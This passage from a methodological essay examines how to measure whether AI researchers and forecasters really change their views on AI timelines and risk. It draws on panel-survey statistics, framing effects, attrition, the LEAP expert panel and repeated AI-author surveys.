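The last assumption is that a person's view in round 3 depends on their view in round 2 and not directly on their view in round 1. Someone who panics about AI after a new model comes out, then returns to their old opinion by the next round, violates this assumption. Such people make the answers in rounds 1 and 3 more alike, and the formula counts their temporary change of mind as unreliability. According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, even minor violations can bias the estimate badly, and when views aren't stable the estimate can be very imprecise even without violations.

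Stability in this sense is also only a correlation. If everyone's estimate of a risk rises by ten points, stability is 1.0 even though everyone has changed their mind. A researcher has to check whether the stayers' average changed as well.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

Converse's 1964 study, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by guessing. But their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did, so the switching didn't seem to reflect lasting changes of opinion.

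Converse proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have a firm opinion that never changes and everyone else answers at random. People who guess give the same answer twice half the time, so if 65% of people are consistent, 70% of everyone must be guessing. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should run things like housing and electric power. Fewer than a fifth of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion about it. The model fitted other questions slightly less well, which Converse attributed to a small "third force" of people who had really changed their minds.

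Achen, Erikson, and Pierce and Rose reanalyzed the same interviews and concluded that people had stable attitudes, which vague questions measured badly. Smith reviews their work in *Nonattitudes* (1981). Converse had anticipated this objection by picking out people who brought up a topic unprompted. They answered the same questions about it much more consistently, so the wording could not be the whole problem. Smith thinks the black and white model is too simple, since there are many degrees between having no idea and having a firm conviction. But neither side thought that much of the switching came from people changing their minds.

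When asked whether AI is dangerous, most AI safety researchers are more like the people in Converse's study who brought up the topic themselves than like people who are guessing. But a person can have a firm opinion about the danger and still have no settled answer to "In what year will there be a 90% chance of full automation?" If so, better wording won't help much, because there is no stable number to measure.

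### Lasting change or a return to a settled view

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned the three-round argument into a general test. They compared two accounts of how people answer. In one, people update, so each answer starts from the last one and new changes tend to stick. In the other, people have a settled view, drift away from it now and then, and come back. The test asks which earlier answer is the better guide to the third:

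expected third answer = constant + b × [w × second answer + (1 − w) × first answer]

If views are settled, the first and second answers are equally informative and w is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer is more informative and w moves towards 1. The other number, b, measures how predictable the answers are overall.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey's 2006 to 2014 panels, which interviewed people three times over four years. They found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the questions, about 40%. The value of w was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the 183.

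One of Kiley and Vaisey's examples is the question of whether abortion should be legal after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second rounds. If all these changes were temporary, about half of those people should have kept their new answer in the third round, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the excess over half, about 18 people, as the evidence of lasting change.

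The number of real converts is probably about twice that. If x people really converted and kept their new answer, and half of the other switchers kept theirs by chance, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, so x = 37. That is still under 2% of the sample, and about one in seven of those who changed their answer. Using their own method, Kiley and Vaisey put lasting change below 1% of people for most questions and below 5% for all of them. Even if these figures were doubled, they would still mean that few people changed their minds lastingly.

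In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley analysed the three panels separately with a different statistical method, which gave them 536 sets of answers. A model of settled views fitted better for 71% of these and a model of updating for 16%, while the rest were unclear. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions. These were about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars, not about opinions.

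These results don't tell us how often people in AI safety change their minds. Questions about gay rights all showed some lasting change, probably because the subject was prominent and leading politicians were changing their own positions. AI has been at least as unsettled a subject. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) also tries to reconcile the findings of stability with a growing body of research, based on longer panels, in which attitudes change after major life events. Moving into a new field and a new circle of friends could well be such an event.

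The test can also miss conversion. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the constant absorbs the change and w doesn't reflect it. If people make one lasting change between the first two rounds and another before the third, their answers look like noise, so someone who carefully revises their AI forecast every year could look like someone who has no idea.

### The same belief and a different question

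A *framing effect* is a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked. It tends to push everybody the same way, so it doesn't cancel out in a large sample as random errors mostly do.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It included questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the respondents were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half were asked how likely HLMI was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Answers to the first question put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away.

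Respondents were assigned a format at random, so a difference in opinion between the two groups is very unlikely to explain the gap. The gap is larger than the 13-year drop in the combined forecast since the 2022 survey. A researcher who used one format in 2022 and the other in 2023 could have found a change of that size when opinions had stayed the same, or missed a real change. The survey's 2016 predecessor, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found effects of this kind in all its forecasting questions, and said there was no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate predictions. Keeping the same mix of formats makes surveys easier to compare, but it doesn't show which format's forecast is more accurate.

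Grace and colleagues found an even larger gap when they asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In the combined forecast, this had a 50% chance of happening by 2116, about 70 years later than HLMI, though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Framing may not explain the whole gap. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Respondents may also think that a job involves more than its tasks.

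Members of the public can be much more sensitive to the format. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, asked college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked people from the same sample for a "1 in X" chance and gave them examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

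The examples may have mattered as much as the format, since the institute changed both at once. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. A person who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1% because it looks like the smallest number available. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom had already thought about these questions. That is plausible, but the institute compared the formats using members of the public.

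### Which question did the experts answer?

The same institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts. One of its questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the closest to what had happened. The institute at first reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. But the experts had predicted the share of panellists who would choose that scenario, not the probability that it would happen.

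Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the EA Forum, spotted the problem. The blogger titotal then explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% of them to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her average expectation for the vote is

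0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute scored forecasts by their squared error, so her best answer was 36%. If it had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the vote she expected in the more likely case. Neither number was her probability of rapid progress.

Probably few panellists did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and one respondent admitted misreading it. The report's footnote had described yet another question, about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. In titotal's view, nobody can now be sure which question the respondents thought they were answering.

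The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but the institute can easily count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking experts about their peers helps to separate a stubborn expert's own opinion from what the group will say. He also pointed out that the report's main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that this was one question out of 18 and that scoring is useful, but thought that one question could not both provide a forecast to score and show how likely experts think rapid progress is. An answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not,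 or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of rapid progress and adding a separate question about the panel's votes.

The episode could also make conversion harder to measure. If the institute repeats the question, some panellists may have read about the dispute and now understand the question correctly. The imaginary panellist who first answered 23% because she thought the question was about probability would then answer 36%, though her view had not changed. She would give the same answer in a third round, which would make her look like a real convert.

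### Words that change their meaning

A question's meaning can change even if its wording doesn't. The General Social Survey asks people how much confidence they have in the federal executive branch. Among people interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, Kiley and Vaisey found a w of 0.95, which makes almost all the change look lasting. But a new president had taken office between the first two interviews, so people were judging a different government. In the 2010 to 2014 panel, when the president stayed the same, w was 0.57.

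Many terms in AI safety could cause the same problem. Someone who took "AI safety" in 2016 to mean preventing a takeover by a superintelligence might have called it overrated. If they now take it to include the misuse of existing systems, they might call it important without having changed their beliefs about either danger. A person's forecast for "AGI" can move by years when they decide that the term does or doesn't include physical work. And someone who has always expected takeoff to last three years will call it slow among people who imagine days, and fast among people who imagine decades.

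A third round won't reveal this kind of drift. People who adopt a new meaning generally keep it, so their answers follow the same pattern as those of people who changed their minds for good. Drift can also look like a composition effect if newcomers learn the current meaning of a word while long-time members keep using the old one. The two groups would then answer the question differently even if they agreed on the substance.

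Researchers can reduce the problem by defining the term in the question, as Grace and colleagues did with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or by asking about specific events. When they have to repeat an old question that uses a vague term, they can also ask respondents what they think the term means.

### Dates and years remaining

Forecasts are also harder to compare because time passes between surveys. In the surveys of AI authors, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved only from 2061 in 2016 to 2060 in 2022, but the number of years remaining fell from 45 to 38. The same results could be reported as almost no change or as HLMI coming seven years closer.

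The two measures can point in opposite directions for someone who hasn't changed their mind. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2045. If HLMI hasn't arrived by 2030 and she has learned nothing else, she should rule out the 20% she had assigned to the years before 2030 and scale up the rest. The probability she gives to HLMI by 2040 is now (50 − 20)/80, or 37.5%, and by 2045 it is (60 − 20)/80, or 50%.

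| Her forecast | In 2020 | In 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance | 2040 | 2045 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 15 |
| Chance within the next ten years | 20% | 37.5% |

Her forecast has changed in three ways, all of which follow from what she believed in 2020. Her predicted date for HLMI has moved five years later, which could look like growing scepticism. She could also seem more alarmed, because the wait she expects is five years shorter and the probability she gives to HLMI arriving within a decade has nearly doubled.

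Someone who always says "20 years away" may be just as consistent. If high-level machine intelligence has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4%, the date by which it is 50% likely to arrive is always 20 years ahead, so it moves a year later every year.

We can tell whether a forecaster has changed her mind by working out what her old forecast implies now, given that the event hasn't happened, and comparing that with her new forecast. This requires several points from each person's original forecast, because we can't tell from a single year how likely she thought the event was to happen by now.

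## Asking the same experts again

Two panel studies asked AI experts to repeat their forecasts, one after three years and the other after nine months. Two other studies brought together people who disagreed about the dangers of AI and recorded whether argument changed their minds. All four included people who aren't AI safety researchers, so they are good evidence about how readily similar people change their minds, but only indirect evidence about the field.

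### How a panel works

To set up a panel, researchers start with a list of the population they want to describe, invite everyone on it or a random sample, and record who answers. When they ask again, they match each person's new answers to their old ones.

Matching also makes the estimate more precise. People usually differ from each other much more than from themselves a year earlier, and matching removes most of the differences between people. If the correlation between people's two answers is r, a panel needs only (1 − r) times as many people as each of two separate samples to measure a change in the average equally well. With the correlation of 0.63 used in the last section, asking 100 people twice measures the change as precisely as asking two separate samples of 270 people each.

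The main weakness of panels is *attrition*, the loss of members who don't answer later rounds. Some members will almost certainly drop out of any long-running study, according to NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026), from a University of Michigan project on such studies. Losing people at random only makes the results less precise. Attrition does more harm when the people who leave are the ones whose views have changed, and researchers can't tell from the panel's own records whether this has happened.

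Suppose 60 out of 100 people support a view in the first round, and 70 of the 100 answer the second round. Support among those 70 has fallen from 60% to 50%. The 30 who dropped out also started at 60%, so their first answers don't set them apart from those who stayed. But their support could now be anywhere from 0 to 100%, which puts support among the original 100 anywhere from 35% to 65%. Support in the whole group could therefore have fallen or risen.

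*Handling attrition in longitudinal studies* argues for dealing with this by using refreshment samples, which are new, randomly chosen people who get the questionnaire at the same time as a later round of the panel. If a fresh sample from the same population showed 44% support in the example, support among the 30 dropouts would have to be about 30%, and the true fall would be 16 points. The British Election Study did this in the sixteenth round of its internet panel. To find out if attrition had skewed its results, it drew about 18,000 people from the polling company YouGov's pool, whether or not they had taken part before.

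In a growing field, the fresh sample has to come from people who were already in the field during the first round. Otherwise, the researcher will mistake newcomers' views for those of the dropouts.

Answering questions can also change people, an effect called panel conditioning. Someone who has given a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) may start to notice news about it, and by the fifth round may have thought about the subject much more than colleagues who never joined. The change of mind may be real, but those colleagues won't have shared it. A refreshment sample of new respondents can reveal a problem but can't show whether conditioning or attrition caused it, because its members have neither answered before nor dropped out.

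Panels that add newcomers also have to balance them against existing members. Pew Research Center's large panel of American adults weights the people recruited in different years so that each group represents the population, then adjusts for gradual attrition. When Pew retired some members of overrepresented groups, it tested the effect by deleting them from two published surveys and reweighting the rest (Pew Research Center, 2021). The share of adults who thought allegations of voter fraud had received too little attention rose from 31% to 32%, and some other results didn't change.

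That one-point rise is a composition effect created by the panel's managers. It would disappear if the comparison included only people who answered on both dates, so a panel needs to report both the change among those people and the average for all its members at each date.

### The authors of 2016, three years later

In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences answered a survey about when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) contacted all 352 again in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*. They got 84 replies, and after exclusions they could match the HLMI forecasts of 49 people, 14% of the original group, to their 2016 forecasts.

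They also surveyed a new sample of authors from the same two conferences in 2018, and 289 of them gave usable forecasts. To combine the answers, they fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three numbers, then took the median of each of the curve's two parameters across respondents. The results were as follows.

| Combined forecast | Matched panel, 2016 | Matched panel, 2019 | Full sample, 2016 | Fresh sample, 2019 |
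|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance | 2037 | 2042 | 2032 | 2034 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2062 | 2076 | 2058 | 2060 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2105 | 2134 | 2106 | 2107 |
| Chance by 2050 | 31% | 18% | 38% | 34% |

The panel's date for a 50% chance moved 14 years later, while the separate samples differed by only two years. Neither change was statistically significant. For the panel, the two main tests gave p-values of 0.10 and 0.11, so a gap this large would appear about one time in ten if there had been no systematic change. This is weak evidence that the 49 became more sceptical. It doesn't show that their views were stable, because the study could not have confirmed a smaller delay, such as five years, either.

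The paper's supplement makes the 14-year figure look less reliable. Each of the 49 experts got the same question format in both surveys: 27 gave years for fixed probabilities, and 22 gave probabilities for fixed periods. In the first group, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40. That moves the date slightly sooner, from 2063 to 2059, counting from when each survey was done. In the second group, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, and within 20 years from 10% to 4%.

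The delay in the combined forecast seems to come almost entirely from 22 people. Their scepticism grew slightly more than it appears, because "within 40 years" meant by 2056 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second. Someone whose forecast hadn't changed should have given a higher probability the second time. On the panel's combined 2016 curve, those three extra years add about five percentage points.

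A test that compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones gave a p-value of 0.026 for the people who gave probabilities and 0.86 for those who gave years. The first result would be significant on its own, but running two tests gives two chances of a fluke. The simplest correction doubles the p-value to 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. There is also no obvious reason why people who happened to get one format in 2016 would change their minds over the next three years when people who got the other didn't. Chance is a fairly good explanation for at least part of the difference.

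A few extreme answers can also skew the results of a panel this small. Among the people who gave years, the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI fell from 11,315 years to 625, while the median rose only from 97 to 100. Somebody must have given an enormous number in 2016 and a much smaller one in 2019, so the means alone would exaggerate how much the panel changed its mind.

None of these results shows how many of the 49 moved in each direction, or how much of that movement was random error.

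Attrition doesn't seem to have severely skewed the panel on the characteristics that Zhang and colleagues could check. The clearest difference was that 14% of the people who replied took their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. In the 2016 survey, researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those educated in North America. Losing more of them may help explain why the panel's 2016 forecast was already four years later than the full sample's. It can't by itself explain why the panel's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, because both figures come from the same people. The people who dropped out might have changed their forecasts differently, though, and we can't tell from their degrees and citations whether they did.

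### Whether the outcome would be good

Zhang and colleagues also repeated a question closer to the concerns of AI safety. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity, from extremely good (scored 2) to extremely bad, such as human extinction (scored −2). Each respondent's score is the average weighted by these probabilities, so someone who gives half to "on balance good" and half to "on balance bad" scores 0.

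The analysis matched 68 people on this question. Their average was 0.48 in 2016 and changed by less than 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.09. A net shift of more than about 0.2 in either direction would be hard to reconcile with the data. However, individual changes of mind could have cancelled each other out, or moderate worries and moderate hopes could both have become extreme, without moving the average.

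Between the full samples, the average rose by 0.09 points, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 5% to 2%. The difference may well be due to chance, since the p-value for the change in the average was 0.08. If it is real, nothing in the panel data suggests that it came from people changing their minds.

### Forecasts of particular achievements

Forty-one people forecast narrower milestones a second time, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant or writing a good history essay for a college class. Each person had forecast only a few of the 18 milestones, so the group for each milestone was tiny. Ten people forecast human-level translation both times, and their combined date for a 50% chance moved from 2023 to 2030. Eight people forecast beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds both times, and their date moved from 2025 to 2022. Only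 two people forecast sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects both times, and their date moved from 2038 to 2405.

The panel's dates moved later for ten milestones and earlier for eight, but the fresh sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of the 18. Its date for a 50% chance of an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller was about 25 years earlier than the 2016 sample's. Only one member of the panel forecast that milestone both times, and that person's second date was 20 years later than the first.

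Zhang and colleagues had changed the question, so this doesn't show that optimistic newcomers replaced researchers who had grown sceptical. In 2016, respondents said when a milestone would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. In 2019, they said when somebody would have achieved it and made the result public. The new standard is harder to meet, because a lab that could build a laundry robot may choose not to.

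Because the 2019 wording was stricter, an earlier date that year is a reasonably clear sign of greater optimism. A later date could mean that panel members doubted the technology, or just that they allowed for the delay between being able to do something and announcing it. The ten milestones that moved later for the panel are therefore not evidence that its members changed their minds. Nor is the one test in which panel members' milestone dates were significantly later (p = 0.04).

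### Why nobody should subtract one result from the other

The HLMI date moved 14 years later among people who answered twice and two years later between the full samples. For several reasons, the difference doesn't show that newcomers pulled the date 12 years earlier, or that they and the people who changed their minds moved it in opposite directions.

The most serious problem is that the two groups answered different questions in 2019. The panel got the 2016 definition, which requires machines to beat human workers at *every* task, on cost as well as quality. The fresh sample got a new definition, which requires machines to collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could meet the new definition while failing at the hardest tasks and costing more than human workers, so it should produce earlier dates from people with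 the same expectations. If the fresh sample had answered the old question, it might have given a date well after 2060, and some of the supposed effect of newcomers would disappear.

The time horizons also differed. Members of the fresh sample who gave probabilities did so for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, while the panel used the same horizons as in 2016, which were 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person's curve is fitted to three points, so moving the last one can change the estimated date for a 50% chance even when the person's beliefs are the same.

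AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warned that this kind of rewording made much of the 2019 data hard to compare with the 2016 survey or with AI Impacts' own 2022 survey of authors. In the comments on *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a member of Zhang's team said that people who had answered in 2016 got exactly the same questions again, and Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts agreed that the matched data were comparable. This is right for HLMI, but the team's paper says that the horizons for the milestones changed from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10, so the team couldn't test the raw answers of panel members who gave probabilities.

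Even with identical questions, the subtraction would fail, because the identity for conversion, entry and exit doesn't hold for medians. The 49 also don't represent stayers well. They had answered the 2016 survey and were willing to answer another, but nobody checked whether they still published at the two conferences, and they were already more sceptical than the full sample in 2016. The fresh sample presumably included many people who had been in the field for years, so it doesn't represent entrants either.

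The panel could still become more useful. For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and gave them the questions they had answered before, but its summary contains no results for this group. Anyone who answered in all three years would provide the third round needed to separate lasting change from random error, though there may be few of them after two rounds of attrition.

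### A panel built to last

Zhang and colleagues turned an old survey into a panel after the fact. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and asked people to sign up for repeated surveys from the start. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes plans to survey them monthly for at least three years, repeating old questions to track both individuals and the group.

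The institute wanted the kind of experts policymakers consult. It compiled lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy organisations. It also let the people it invited recommend others. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in industry, 68 were economists and 119 were policy specialists. LEAP also has about 60 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

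LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median completion time for a survey is 44 minutes for experts and 90 for superforecasters. The number of experts who finished fell by 23% between the first survey and the second, then by only 4% between the second and third. Panels often follow this pattern because the least committed members tend to leave early.

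To account for people who never respond, LEAP uses a method called raking, which adjusts each person's weight until the panel matches the original invitation list on age, experience, gender, continent, education, employment at a top AI lab and ties to effective altruism. People with such ties made up 14% of the list but 28% of those who answered the first survey, so each of their answers counts less than half as much as it would without weighting. Staff of top labs were 18% of the list but only 8% of respondents, so their answers count for more. Murphy and colleagues found that the weighting did not change their main results.

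Raking can correct only for differences the institute has recorded. If some computer scientists drop out because they now find AI forecasts silly, the remaining computer scientists of the same age and experience won't represent them, whatever their weights.

### What changed in nine months

In the first survey, LEAP's members forecast how important AI would be to society by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking of inventions devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each member divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level. For example, someone who put 50% each on levels 7 and 8 has an expected level of 7.5.

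The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in the eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters had by then answered it twice.

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
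| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to everyone moving a tenth of their probability up by two levels. Most people (74%) ended up within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

In a group of 264, those percentages mean that about 40 people had large rises and 29 had large falls. If all the large movements were random error, we would expect about as many rises as falls, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance nearly one time in five. So the large individual movements aren't good evidence that many people came to hold a much higher view of AI.

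The change in the averages is better evidence. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, 74% of people being within one level implies a standard deviation of about 0.9. LEAP had 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 people were experts, and the average of 204 such changes would typically be off by only about 0.06. The experts' average rose by three times that, and by the same calculation the superforecasters' average rose by more than three times its own likely error. Both groups probably did raise their forecasts, mostly through many small revisions.

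Summarizing the same answers by the level each person thought most likely makes the change look much larger. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice went from level 7 (38%) to level 8 (43%). But someone who puts 31% on level 7 and 30% on level 8 needs to move only one or two points of probability to switch. Counting these switches as conversions would exaggerate how far people moved.

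The panel itself could have caused the rise. Over several months, its experts took surveys full of background data on AI, and they could see published summaries of what other members thought. Members of the public in the panel also took LEAP's surveys, and their answers changed by only 0.07, so taking the surveys doesn't seem to push answers up by itself. But the public might respond differently from experts to the same material, and only a fresh sample of experts could settle the question.

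Attrition is unlikely to have created the rise among the matched members, but the original members who dropped out may have moved less. At most about 400 experts and superforecasters answered the first survey, so at least 66% of them also answered the eighth. For the average change across the original group to be zero, the missing third would have had to lower their forecasts by 0.4 or 0.5 of a level. This is possible, but that is about twice as far as the matched members raised theirs.

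A third round would show more about whether these changes last, but the institute's reports on the next two surveys, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, cover May to July 2026 and mention no other repeated question. The May–June survey included a new question that would be particularly worth repeating, on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert's estimate was 10% if AI progress is rapid up to 2030 and 2% if it is slow. Repeating the question would let LEAP measure conversion on AI risk as well as on AI's importance.

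In the eighth survey, experts also forecast when most LEAP members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median answer was 2050. Comparing this with answers to the disputed question in the first survey can't measure a change of mind, because that question was about which scenario panellists would choose in 2030.

### How many members work on AI safety

Murphy and colleagues don't count the AI safety researchers on the panel. Their closest measure is a label for ties to effective altruism, which covers anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or on global catastrophic or existential risks. It also covers people who publicly endorse effective altruism or describe themselves as close to it, and people who have had funding ties to it, directly or through an employer. They deliberately made the label broad to give an upper limit on these ties.

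If 28% of all 339 experts had the label, that would be about 95 people. The number who work mainly on AI safety must be lower, possibly much lower, since a policy researcher could get the label just because a grant paid for some of her employer's work. The eighth survey's published highlights don't give separate results for this group, so we can't tell from them whether safety researchers' views changed more or less than those of other experts.

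The weighting reduces the influence of people who are likely to belong to the AI safety community, which makes LEAP a worse guide to that community but a better one to the experts whom policymakers consult. A researcher with access to the individual answers could instead analyse the labelled members separately. Even 50 matched people would be as large a group as Zhang's panel, with the advantage that they could be surveyed again through LEAP.

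### Trying to change people's minds

LEAP mostly tracks how its members' views change over time. The same institute has also studied whether argument can change the minds of people who disagree about catastrophic risks.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and could then revise them. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

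The institute concluded that each side had hardly moved in response to the other's arguments. After months of discussion, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The groups also still disagreed widely about when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2050, and experts gave 45.5%, though only about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered that question.

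The tournament covered many subjects, and participants may have spent little time on AI, so in spring 2023 the institute ran a smaller study on AI alone. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It included 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, questioned each other and tried to identify future events that would change their minds.

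The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap between the groups shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but percentage points understate differences between small probabilities. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling of the odds as an equal step, the gap shrank by only 8%.

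Even this may overstate the effect of the arguments. The institute chose participants for their strongly opposed views, and regression to the mean would bring such groups slightly closer together without any discussion. A comparison group that forecast twice without debating in between would have shown how much of the movement to expect anyway.

These results are some of the best evidence that a good explanation of the other side's case doesn't quickly convert people who already have a considered view of AI risk. They are weaker evidence about newcomers, because most participants in the 2023 study had chosen a side before it began. A student who first meets both sets of arguments on a fellowship may be much easier to persuade. An eight-week study also can't rule out slower changes, such as those that follow a new job or several years of watching AI develop.

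By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the institute found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The results therefore gave neither group much reason to defer to the other on the questions that no one could yet check.

Superforecasters seem to have changed their views more in response to the news than to people who disagreed with them. Their forecasts of AI's importance rose almost twice as much as the experts' did in the nine months between LEAP's two surveys, when there was no organised attempt to persuade them. But a person can decide that AI will matter as much as electricity without thinking it any more likely to kill everyone.

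## Asking a fresh sample of AI authors each time

Thousands of experts have answered surveys about AI, but few have answered the same one twice. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers at AI Impacts and their collaborators asked people who had recently published at leading AI venues nearly identical questions. Each survey drew a fresh sample, so the series is a repeated cross-section of AI authors, not a panel.

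| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Publication venues covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share giving that outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

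The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the second and third surveys. A smaller share of respondents in the third survey than in the second gave a substantial chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Support for safety research had risen by 2022 and then levelled off.

Luck in sampling doesn't explain the larger changes. Grace and colleagues compared answers from people who named the years by which HLMI would become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. After trimming extreme answers, they found that the average wait for a 50% chance fell by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The 10-point fall in concern and the 19-point rise in support for safety research are each about four times their standard errors. The later rise in support, from 68% to 70%, is smaller than its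 standard error, so it could easily be chance.

### Four new venues

The 2022 survey went to a random half of the people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023, the team wrote to everyone it could reach, about 20,000 people, who had published in 2022 at those conferences or at four other venues. Inviting a random half doesn't bias the sample, but adding venues could, because the new ones attract a wider range of specialists, who may have expected HLMI sooner all along.

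Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing people within the 2023 survey. About 58% of participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, and their forecast date for HLMI differed by about a quarter of a year from that of participants from the new venues. A survey of only the original conferences would therefore have found nearly the same 13-year drop. The item-by-item comparison covers only forecasts of dates, so it gives less reassurance about the questions on bad outcomes and safety research.

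The check rules out a venue effect on the HLMI date, but not an effect of turnover within venues. If many new authors with short timelines had begun publishing at all six venues in 2022, the venues would have agreed with each other and the HLMI date would still have moved earlier.

### Who answered

Only 17% of the people contacted in 2022 replied, and 15% in 2023. The average answer can therefore change because different members of the same population reply, which would be a composition effect in the sample rather than in the field.

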